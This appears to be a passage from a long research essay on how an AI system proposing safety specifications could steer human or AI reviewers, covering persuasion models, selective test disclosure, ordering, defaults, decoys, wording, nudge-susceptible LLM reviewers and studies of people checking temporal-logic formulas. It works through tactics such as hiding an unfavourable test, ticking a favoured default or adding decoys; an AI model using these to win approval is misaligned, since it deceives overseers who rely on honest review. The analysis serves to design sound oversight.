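The offer of 1.8 seconds works because the proposer knows the reviewer's ideal. Suppose the ideal is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.0 seconds. A reviewer with an ideal of 0.7 accepts up to 1.2, and one with an ideal of 1.0 accepts up to 1.8. If the proposer knows which reviewer it faces, it can offer that reviewer's limit and get 1.5 on average. Otherwise it should offer 1.2, which both accept, because 1.8 would be rejected half the time and average only 1.0. Knowing the reviewer's ideal therefore gains the proposer 0.3 seconds on average.

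Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, worked out the best menu for a proposer that knows only how likely the reviewer is to hold each possible ideal. Under some conditions, such as when ideals become rarer closer to the proposer's, it should offer every option between the fallback and its own ideal. The reviewer then often gets exactly what they want. If ideals become more common closer to the proposer's, it may do best by offering only its own ideal. A proposer that doesn't know the reviewer's ideal can thus lose most of its power, which supports keeping models of humans out of the selection step.

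A system whose only goal is approval has no reason to push for a limit of 1.8. Its safest offer is 1.0, the reviewer's ideal. In this model, the harm comes from combining knowledge of the reviewer with a goal other than approval. This no longer holds when the reviewer can't see directly whether a candidate is good.

### Choosing which test results to show

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The judge knows all this, updates correctly on the result and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

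For specifications, suppose that 30 of 100 candidates are sound and that the reviewer approves any candidate with at least a 50% chance of being sound. Without tests, the reviewer rejects them all. Two simulations are available, one in which a person walks into the robot's path and one in which a person crawls into it. Sound candidates pass both. Of the 70 unsound ones, 40 fail the walking test and the other 30 fail only the crawling test.

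If the interface shows both results, the reviewer approves the 30 sound candidates. If it shows only the walking test, the reviewer approves all 60 candidates that passed it, because half of them are sound. Every displayed result is true. The reviewer may know that the proposer left out the crawling test to win more approvals, but this doesn't change each candidate's 50% chance of being sound.

This is the best the proposer can do. If a share q of the unsound candidates passes, the chance that a passing candidate is sound is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q). This chance is at least 0.5 only if q is at most 3/7. When q is 3/7, the share of all candidates that pass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The reviewer's beliefs must also average to the starting figure, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

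More generally, if a share p of the candidates is sound and the reviewer demands confidence t, with t above p, the proposer can get at most a share p/t of all the candidates approved. A reviewer who demands 75% confidence approves at most 40 of the 100, and one who demands 90% approves at most 33. People who review safety specifications should probably demand high confidence, because the proposer then gains much less from persuasion.

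The walking test does not help the reviewer. Rejecting everything gives the right decision on 70 candidates, and so does following the test, which makes the reviewer right about the 30 sound candidates and the 40 that failed the test. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this result to an AI system that has the answers to many yes-or-no questions and whose objective is to get a person to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are independent of one another, the person guesses no better with the system's optimal signals than from the base rates alone. If the answers are related, as they might be for candidates that share a clause, the person can gain, but their score never rises by more than half. In one example with six questions, it rises by about 26%.

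The proposer can do this while knowing little about the reviewer, but it does need an accurate estimate of how many candidates are sound. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors persuaded optimally, half of those convicted were guilty, so only 20% of all defendants are guilty. If the earlier evidence was always complete, 40% are guilty. Suppose a menu-building system makes the same kind of inference from past approvals and wrongly concludes that 40% of candidates are sound. It will choose a test that two thirds of unsound candidates pass. A reviewer who knows that only 20% are sound will calculate that a passing candidate has a 27% chance of being sound, and will reject them all.

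*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) combines the two kinds of power by letting one proposer choose both the candidate and the evidence. Choosing the evidence makes the proposer more powerful when it expects the reviewer's wishes to differ enough from its own.

### Hidden tests and competing advisers

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the proposer commits to a test and reports whatever it shows. They prove that no other form of communication would benefit the proposer more, so the proposer can get at most 60 approvals from a reviewer who reasons correctly.

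A real proposer might also run further tests in private and show only the good results. In the simple case this gains nothing, because the reviewer already approves every candidate that passes and knows that every candidate that fails is unsound. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that private testing matters when there is a middle option, such as approving a robot for one aisle only. If a first test leads the reviewer to choose the middle option, the proposer is tempted to test again and report only a success. If the reviewer is unsure enough about how many tests the proposer can run, the reviewer will discount the proposer's reports, and the proposer will lose some of the benefit of persuasion.

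If the reviewer knows how many tests the proposer can run, the proposer can recover that benefit by disclosing them all. A complete test log would not protect the reviewer from a well-chosen test, and could make the test more persuasive. Reviewers would gain more if they could run the crawling simulation themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra information helps a judge who is about to convict, because the prosecutor's test has left the judge exactly undecided between convicting and acquitting.

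Another defence is to consult several systems with different biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor whose AI assistants each favour their own sponsor's drugs. If every relevant drug company sponsors an assistant, the biases cancel when averaged. Collina and colleagues prove that competition can give the user results as good as those from a perfectly aligned system. The main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' preferences comes close to the user's own. The strongest result also requires that a perfectly aligned system could have taught the user which action is best.

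Suppose one system prefers that the robot stop instantly, another prefers 2.0 seconds, and each system's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The average of their preferences is −(x − 1)² − 1, which is highest at x = 1.0, the reviewer's ideal. If the two systems instead prefer 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, every weighted average peaks between those two values, above the reviewer's ideal, and the guarantee fails. Adding more systems helps only if some are biased in the other direction.

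Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then judge them again using up to 100 rephrasings of the same prompt. The best weighted combination came much closer to the original judgements than any single rephrasing did. This was a fairly easy case, because rephrasings naturally scatter around the original. But across many questions, combinations of different language models' survey answers also matched individual people's answers better than any one model's did.

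### When the reviewer can't judge the candidates

A reviewer who can't evaluate a formula may become too suspicious. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer that picks one policy from a hidden pool. In its example, a policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, and x averages 1, so a policy drawn at random benefits both parties on average. If the pool has one to three policies, a responder who can never evaluate proposals should accept the proposer's favourite. If it has four or more, the responder should reject the favourite because it is too likely to be harmful.

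The main version has eight policies, and the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. The proposer doesn't know whether the responder can evaluate it, so it offers a policy that is good for both in about 84% of cases. A responder who can't evaluate the proposal still accepts only about 17% of the time, because accepting more often would tempt the proposer to offer worse policies. Overall, the two sides agree about a third of the time.

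Choosing a policy at random would give both the proposer and the responder higher average payoffs. The proposer's would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03, because the responder would no longer have to wonder why the proposer picked that policy. Teaching the responder to evaluate proposals also helps both, up to a point.

Menus can restore trust, but they may need to be long. In the example, a responder who can't evaluate any of the options will pick one blindly only if the proposer shows at least 37% of a large pool. Under the same assumptions, a pool of 20 requires a menu of eight. The policies on a menu of three would have an average x of about 2.8, so picking one blindly would leave the responder worse off on average than rejecting them all. Real reviewers may well be more trusting than this, in which case they would approve an option from the three-item menu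 and bear the loss.

### Counting the possible menus

A cruder measure of the power to select counts the different menus a selection rule could produce, without assuming anything about goals or beliefs. If a menu lists three candidates in order from a pool of 20, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible menus, and specifying one takes log₂ 6,840, or about 12.7 bits. If the interface also marks one of the three as recommended, there are 20,520 possible menus, or about 14.3 bits.

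Designers can use this count to see how much freedom a rule leaves. A fixed public order, such as shortest stopping time first, removes 2.6 bits. Dropping the recommendation removes another 1.6 bits, which leaves about 10 bits for the choice of the three candidates. A larger pool adds freedom, so an ordered menu of three drawn from 200 candidates has 22.9 bits even without a recommendation.

These numbers are upper bounds on how much information the choice of menu can carry, and they don't measure influence. One of the 6,840 menus could be drawn at random, with no aim behind it, and a reviewer who ignores the order gets no information from it. The reviewer approves one of the 20 candidates or none, so the decision can reflect at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, of the information that went into the menu. But a single bit is enough to decide between a limit of 0.5 seconds and one of 2 seconds.

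### Picking the best of n

AI developers often have a model produce n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. A selection rule that scores n candidates and shows the winner does the same thing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far selection moves the distribution of outputs. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection changes each output's probability, taken over the outputs that selection produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

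The shift can be calculated by ranking all possible outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1. One random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. The shift is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n outputs, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many researchers had used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the n outputs are unlikely to include duplicates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs,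 such as a stopping time.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n outputs beats a new random output at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the new output has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of all n + 1. For n = 64, the limit is about 98.5%.

The effect of a 3.2-nat shift can vary greatly with how common a flaw already is. Suppose 5% of candidates fail to cover maintenance staff, and the score ranks these above all others. The highest-scoring of 64 candidates will then have the flaw 96% of the time, since the chance that none of the 64 has it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. If only one candidate in a thousand has the flaw, the highest-scoring one will have it 6% of the time. The bound is the same whether the score measures merit or predicted approval, so it limits how far selection can move the candidates but not in which direction.

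### Reviewers who skim or misread

The proposer model and the persuasion model give the proposer a goal and some knowledge of the reviewer, which a random draw or a solver doesn't have. They also assume that the reviewer reads everything and interprets it correctly. The responder in the cherry-picking model may be unable to judge a proposal, but knows this and allows for it. The counts of menus and the best-of-n bound don't describe the reviewer. None of these models includes inattention or misreading, and either could make steering much stronger than the first two models predict.

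Suppose the reviewer of the same 100 candidates treats any passed test as proof that a candidate is sound. The proposer can then choose a test so easy that every candidate passes. The reviewer approves all 100 and is right about 30, compared with 70 for someone who rejects everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be the reason.

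Order has no effect in the proposer model, because the reviewer compares every candidate on the menu. But a busy reviewer might accept the first candidate that seems no worse than the current limit. If the proposer's 1.8-second candidate comes before the 1.2-second rival, this reviewer approves 1.8 seconds without reading the rival.

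## Experiments on order, defaults, decoys and wording

Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied skimming and misreading for decades by changing how options appear and counting what people choose. Their subjects were mostly voters, shoppers and students choosing among hotels, gambles, pension plans and the like. But the designer of a menu of specifications has to make the same decisions about order, defaults and wording as the people who designed those choices.

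### Order

Since 1975, California has used a lottery to set the order of names on ballots for statewide offices. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used that lottery to measure the effect of position in elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first had no detectable effect for major-party candidates. In primaries it gained them one to three percentage points, and in nonpartisan races it gained candidates about three. Voters in those contests can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart, which suggests that position matters most to people who have little other information, much like a reviewer who can barely distinguish three formulas.

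Specialists respond to order too. The National Bureau of Economic Research emails a weekly list of new working papers, and for years its order was effectively random. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues found that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the paper at the top.

Raluca Ursu's study of hotel searches on Expedia helps explain such results. Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order. Ursu found that a higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but no more likely to book it once they had clicked. Order thus seems to affect mainly what people look at. If so, it should hardly affect a reviewer who reads every candidate on a menu of three, but a reviewer given a menu of thirty may not read the last ten. With a shorter menu, though, the selection rule leaves out more of the pool.

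### Defaults

Defaults have larger effects. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people, some of whom had to opt in to an option while others had to opt out. The average effect was d = 0.68, meaning that the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

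That figure is the gap between the results of two opposite defaults. Suppose reviewers would otherwise split evenly between the robot's candidates A (stops within 0.5 seconds, 40 false stops a day) and B (2 seconds, 5 false stops), and the default shifts choices equally in both directions. About 64 in 100 would then approve B if B were already ticked when the screen opened, and 36 if A were.

The average is a poor predictor of a default's effect in any particular interface. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found that the default significantly reduced uptake. Chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the variation in results.

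Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why defaults work. People may take the default as advice, see switching as losing something they already have, or avoid the effort of changing it. Two coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each mechanism. Defaults worked better in studies that scored higher on advice or prior possession, but the effort of switching made no measurable difference. The ratings are informed guesses about what people were thinking, and the result for possession weakened under another statistical method. Even so, a ticked box that is easy to untick may still do harm, since reviewers may leave it ticked because they trust whoever ticked it.

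A recommendation from an AI system is especially likely to look like advice, because the system has examined many more candidates than the reviewer. Following it may be sensible. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever set them, so reviewers who know that a system was tuned to win approval might discount its recommendation. In another, labelling a policy "status quo", even arbitrarily, made it more attractive. An interface that marks one specification as "currently in force" could therefore help that specification without recommending it.

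In four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and their advantage was trivial or absent when people took longer. Defaults are therefore probably less of a concern for a reviewer who spends a day on one specification than for one who has forty to approve in an afternoon.

### Decoys

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, beers, restaurants and other products, each described by two attributes. They compared choices between two options with choices that included a third, a decoy that was plainly worse than one of the two (the target) but not worse than the other. Students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time, but adding it raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average. This contradicts the assumption in most models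 of choice that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular.

The effect was weaker when the same students chose twice. Ninety-three of them repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, and the target's share was only 3 percentage points higher with the decoy than without it. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

The robot's menu could contain a decoy for either A or B. Candidate C is already a decoy for A. A new candidate E, with a limit of 2.5 seconds and 6 false stops, would be a decoy for B because it is slower than B and causes more false stops. A doesn't clearly beat E, because E is slower than A but causes far fewer false stops.

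Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons why a decoy might work. Reviewers might count how often each candidate beats another on a single attribute. When A and B are the only candidates, each wins once. Adding E gives B three wins, because B beats A on false stops and beats E on both attributes. A has two wins, over B and E on speed, and E has one, over A on false stops. Reviewers might also judge a difference relative to the range of values among the candidates. B is 1.5 seconds slower than A, which is the whole range when they are the only candidates but three quarters of it once E extends the range to 2 seconds.

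C would probably be a stronger decoy than E. C equals A on speed and is worse only on false stops, and decoys of that design raised their target's share of choices by 13 points. Decoys that were worse than the target on both attributes, as E is, raised it by 8 points, perhaps because people found it harder to see that they were worse. If reviewers would otherwise split evenly between A and B, adding C would give A about 63% of the choices, and adding E would give B about 58%.

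Later experiments give reason to doubt even these modest figures. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies of decoys. In 27 tests where people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one attribute of the options, the decoy never significantly increased the share who chose its target. For example, 62% of people preferred an orange to an apple, and 63% preferred it when a mouldy orange was added to the choice.

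The same decoys could work when people saw only numbers. Frederick and colleagues offered a choice between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a slightly worse version of the risky gamble as a decoy. The decoy raised the risky gamble's share of choices from 14% to 28% when they gave the chance of winning as a percentage, but only from 24% to 26% when they showed it as the shaded part of a wheel. Decoys worked in four out of five of the team's tests with purely numerical options.

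Yang and Lynn reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014). They tried 91 times to produce a decoy effect and got 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than the statistical power of their studies would predict. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on conditions that many of the failed studies didn't meet. People have to notice that the decoy is worse than the target, and they must not already strongly prefer one of the main options or strongly dislike the decoy. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim considerably. E probably wouldn't sway a safety engineer with firm views about delay, or a reviewer who sees only raw formulas and can't tell that E is worse than B.

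An interface that helps reviewers by summarising each candidate as a stopping time and a number of false stops could also help a decoy work. Reviewers can easily see that E is worse than B, and they see it in numbers, the format in which decoys work best. Replacing the numbers with pictures might not solve this. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* distinguishes visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those they don't, such as colour. A drawing of the robot's stopping distance shows an amount, so it may work more like a number than like a mouldy orange.

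Software can easily remove true decoys by deleting any candidate that another candidate matches or beats on every displayed attribute. This filter would miss near-decoys, which are slightly better than the target on one attribute. In one of Frederick and colleagues' numerical tests, a television that cost $11 less than the target but had a much worse picture raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. Similarly, a candidate with a limit of 2.5 seconds and 4 false stops would pass the filter because it causes one fewer false stop than B, but it might still make B look like the sensible choice.

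### Wording

In the best-known framing experiment, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% of them chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

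The effect has been replicated, but the first estimate of its size was too high. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about d = 0.60, roughly half the original. An earlier meta-analysis of framing in risky choices, which Jachimowicz and colleagues cite for comparison, found an average effect of 0.31.

Researchers disagree about whether the two versions mean the same thing, because a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. David Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200", although later experiments by other researchers found framing effects even with such wording. Explanations of specifications can be ambiguous in the same way. A formula specifies whether 2 seconds is a maximum or an exact value, but an ordinary-language explanation of it can leave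 this unclear, and a reviewer may rely on the explanation alone.

Risk figures are the closest parallel to the disease problem. An interface could describe the same robot as stopping in time on 99.9% of occasions or as failing to do so once in every thousand. Showing both descriptions together would make either one less likely to determine the approver's decision.

### The dispute over average size

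Researchers have long disagreed about how large these effects are in general. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43 for nudges, which change how choices are presented without changing the options or incentives. However, journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with several statistical models of that bias. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. They found strong evidence against any average effect for interventions that change the information people receive, including its wording. The estimate for changes in the structure of a choice, which include defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but its plausible range extended up to 0.43,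 so the evidence on these changes was inconclusive.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 0.68 that Jachimowicz and colleagues report for defaults. They also checked for publication bias, and one of their methods suggested that studies with larger effects were missing. Adding estimates for those studies raised the average to 0.80. But they warned that another of their checks is unreliable when results vary this much, and the two teams analysed different collections of studies. Defaults probably have a real average effect, but it may well be smaller than 0.68.

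Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the publication problem by obtaining the records of two American units that run such trials for governments. The average intervention raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points across 126 trials with 23 million people, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. They attributed much of the gap to publication bias, which small samples made worse. The government trials mostly changed letters, emails and similar messages, so they provide better evidence about wording than about defaults.

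The blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions means little. Maier's team agreed that the variation is an important issue in *Rejoinder*, published on Bayesian Spectacles. Their letter had already noted that some nudges might work even if the average effect is close to zero. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) has since reached a similarly negative conclusion about a narrower group of interventions. Bartoš, a member of Maier's team, also co-wrote that paper.

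Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) defends the published effects. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. To account for this, the bias-corrected models assume that true effects follow a bell curve around zero and that researchers left most negative results unpublished. The data would also fit a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges have almost no effect, a few have large effects and hardly any backfire. Replication Index calculates that even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges with positive effects have an average effect of 0.26. It also estimates that about 72% of the significant positive findings would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

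The 0.26 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any bell curve centred near zero has a positive half, whose average is always positive. Someone who plans a nudge without knowing which half it will fall into can't count on 0.26.

For specifications, however, the spread of effects matters more than their average, because a default also steers reviewers when it drives them away from the recommended candidate. If effects have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the model by Maier and colleagues, their average size regardless of direction is about 0.24. Under one standard conversion for a choice between two options, an effect of d turns an even split into a share of (1 + sin d)/2 for the favoured option, so an effect of 0.24 would turn 50–50 into 62–38.

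A team that can test layouts could find one with a larger effect than average. Suppose it tries 20 layouts whose effects vary that much and measures each one accurately. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning layout would have an expected effect of 0.04 + 1.87 × 0.3, or about 0.60. That would turn an even split into 78–22. Layouts of one menu probably differ less than nudges in health, finance and food do, so the true gain would be smaller. But even if the average effect is near zero, reviewers could still be swayed by a system that searches for the layouts that work, as some systems that learn to arrange choices do.

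### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system could check the menu before a person sees it, or approve routine specifications by itself. This would protect against steering only if the AI were harder to steer than a person.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested this with a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes. A table shows what each kind of prize is worth but hides how many of each a basket contains, and the player spends points to uncover each number. A good player uncovers only enough numbers to choose well. Cherep and colleagues gave a text version to eight language models and compared their play with records of human play.

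In some rounds, the game offered a default basket, the one with the most total prizes. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time in rounds without the offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted it about as often as people did. Accepting was usually a good choice, and people's average earnings rose from about 161 points to 175 with the default. The models earned at least as much. But people accepted the default equally often whether or not it was the best basket, so they gained because it was good on average rather than because they could tell when to accept it.

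A random suggestion is a better test of judgement. In other rounds, the game suggested a random basket at the start and revealed its largest number for free. People took the suggested basket 37% of the time, and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them examples of human play didn't remove the difference.

*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), the published version of the study, again found that nudges influenced models far more than people, towards both better and worse choices. It tested fourteen models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, according to Dolan's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (2026). When the game made it cheaper to inspect a prize that wasn't worth inspecting, people inspected it 57% of the time and most models 83% to 100% of the time. But when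 a suggestion came after they had already chosen, some models followed it only 7% to 13% of the time, compared with 25% for people.

Newer reasoning models, which spend more computation before they answer, sometimes came close to human levels. The researchers estimated that running agents this way could cost 30 to 100 times as much, a serious expense for a shopping assistant but probably a minor one for a specification that will govern a warehouse for years. The strongest models of late 2026, which are newer than those in the study, may do better, but somebody would have to test them before relying on them as reviewers.

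Ordinary security filters won't catch this problem, because a ticked box contains no instruction for them to remove. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that nudges, unlike attacks that hide hostile instructions in a page, are a normal part of how interfaces look. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) study changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice any worse for human readers. A person who inspected a menu changed in this way might find nothing wrong with it.

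One advantage of AI reviewers is that they can review the same menu repeatedly without remembering it. Three candidates can appear in six orders, and the interface can recommend any one of them or none, which makes 24 versions. A program could show an AI reviewer all 24 in separate sessions and flag the specification for closer study if the answer changes. This would reveal the effects of order and defaults. Detecting a decoy would take further runs with one candidate removed. Rearranging the menu would not reveal an error that the AI makes in every version.

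### Trained reviewers and serious decisions

Evidence from medicine suggests that wording could sway people who approve safety specifications, even though they should know more than students choosing a beer and have more reason to be careful. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues described surgery and radiation for lung cancer to doctors, patients and business students. Radiation carried less immediate risk, and 18% of all respondents preferred it when the figures gave the chance of survival, compared with 44% when they gave the chance of death. The effect was no smaller among the doctors than among the patients or students.

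Adding options can also change doctors' choices, though not always in the way a decoy does. Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked family doctors about a patient with hip arthritis who might need surgery. With one drug left to try, 53% of the doctors referred the patient to a surgeon without trying it. With two left, 72% referred the patient without trying either, although the second drug gave them no new reason to avoid the first. Choosing between the drugs was apparently harder than prescribing neither. Similarly, a menu with A and two nearly identical versions of B might push reviewers towards A, or lead them to reject the whole menu.

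These doctors were answering questions about imaginary patients. There is less evidence about decisions with real consequences. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested whether the effects of defaults differed between field and laboratory experiments, and whether they differed when choices cost people real money. They found no significant difference in either case. But with 58 varied comparisons, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, and losing part of a study payment is much less serious than approving a robot that could injure someone.

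A deeper difference is that most of these experiments had no wrong answer. Someone who prefers radiation or the cheaper beer has made no mistake, so researchers can show only that the presentation changed the choice. That is enough when a reviewer choosing between A and B weighs delay against false stops, but not when a candidate has a flaw, as with the list specification that an empty result would satisfy. A reviewer might switch readily between two sound candidates and still reject a flawed one wherever it appears on the menu. To find out, researchers would have to put flawed specifications on menus, vary which specifications come first or carry a recommendation, and count how many of the flawed ones reviewers approve.

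## Experiments on people checking formal specifications

Several research teams have asked people to judge formal specifications, and some mixed flawed specifications with sound ones. These experiments measure how often reviewers catch a flawed specification. They don't measure how showing several candidates together influences the choice among them, because participants judged each specification separately. But the detection rate determines how much harm that influence can do. If reviewers can't tell flawed candidates from sound ones, what they approve depends largely on which candidates they are shown.

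### A formula in plain words

Most of these experiments use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its operator G ("globally") means that something holds at every moment, and F ("finally") means that it holds at some moment. Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds time limits and measured quantities such as speed, which makes it useful for robots. The warehouse robot's candidate B, which requires a stop within 2 seconds when a person enters the zone, could look like this:

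G (person in zone → F[0, 2] (speed = 0))

At every moment, if a person is in the zone, then at some moment within the next 2 seconds the robot's speed is zero.

That sounds like the original wish, but F only requires the robot to stand still for a single moment. The robot could halt for an instant, drive on towards the person and halt again just under 2 seconds later. Replacing "speed = 0" with "G[0, 5] (speed = 0)" would fix this by requiring it to stand still for five seconds. Reviewers who only check whether the formula resembles the wish will probably miss the problem. They have to look for behaviour that satisfies the formula but is still wrong.

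### The capture-the-flag experiment

Researchers often describe such formulas as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and found that none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors. They then tested the claim on 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups.

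Each participant judged 30 cases out of a set of 60. Each case paired a grid map for a game of capture the flag with a specification that limited how the blue team could move. Blue won by bringing the flag home without running into any of the red players, who never moved. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. They also rated their confidence, and they earned more money for each correct answer.

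On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the cases were valid.

Participants tended to err towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications (d = 0.82), but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12). Both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one. A reviewer who does this with candidate B will picture a robot that stops and stays put, and will approve the formula.

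Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (d = 0.09). Those more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong. A manager who asks reviewers how sure they are will therefore learn little about whether they are right, even if the reviewers are experts.

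Presentation made less difference than participants expected. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats. Complexity had no significant effect either, although the longest specification had only 49 symbols. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit. Still, reviewers may like an interface that translates formulas into English even if it doesn't help them catch more mistakes.

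Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as an estimate of how well people check real robots. The game was new to all the participants, and a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar. An engineer who has worked with warehouse robots for years would know which failures to look for, but real specifications are usually much longer.

One of their suggestions for future work is to show people several specifications and ask which is valid, because a reviewer can't then simply say yes. This might reduce the bias towards approval, but the order of the options, defaults and decoys could then influence which specification people choose.

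### Asking reviewers to show their work

In a follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), Siu and several colleagues tried a method from teaching, where students often learn more if they have to produce something. They recruited 55 adults for a simpler game, in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps while staying more than one space away from red players. Participants read ten specifications and decided whether each one guaranteed a win.

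One group only read the specifications. Two other groups had to draw routes that obeyed the specification, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

The group that only read was right 62% of the time. The groups that drew routes were right 66% of the time without the software's feedback and 67% with it. The three groups did not differ significantly, and all did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Drawing routes increased the time people spent from about 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. A quarter of all participants reported some confusion or frustration.

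The routes people drew help to explain why the extra work achieved so little. When a specification was flawed, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who gave the right answer. They understood the formula well enough to follow it, but three winning routes don't show that every route obeying it wins. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the red players to catch it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for routes that obey the specification but lose, or having software find them.

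The two experiments had different numbers of possible answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable. If people either know an answer or guess evenly among the options, a score of 45% with three options means they knew about 18% of the answers, and a score of 65% with two options means they knew 30%. Both figures are low for people meant to be the last check on a safety rule.

The bias towards approval did not reappear in the follow-up, where accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid. The change of game or the smaller number of answers might explain this. The evidence that people check formulas poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they err towards approval.

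### The missing "always"

Some misreadings are predictable. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of steps without clock times. They began after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor anyone else in the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic.

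A survey tested students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When 57 students translated short formulas into English, 23% of their answers were wrong, compared with 15% of the researchers' answers. When translating English into formulas, the students got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers 28%. This gives some support to having AI write specifications and people review them, since people seem to read formulas better than they write them.

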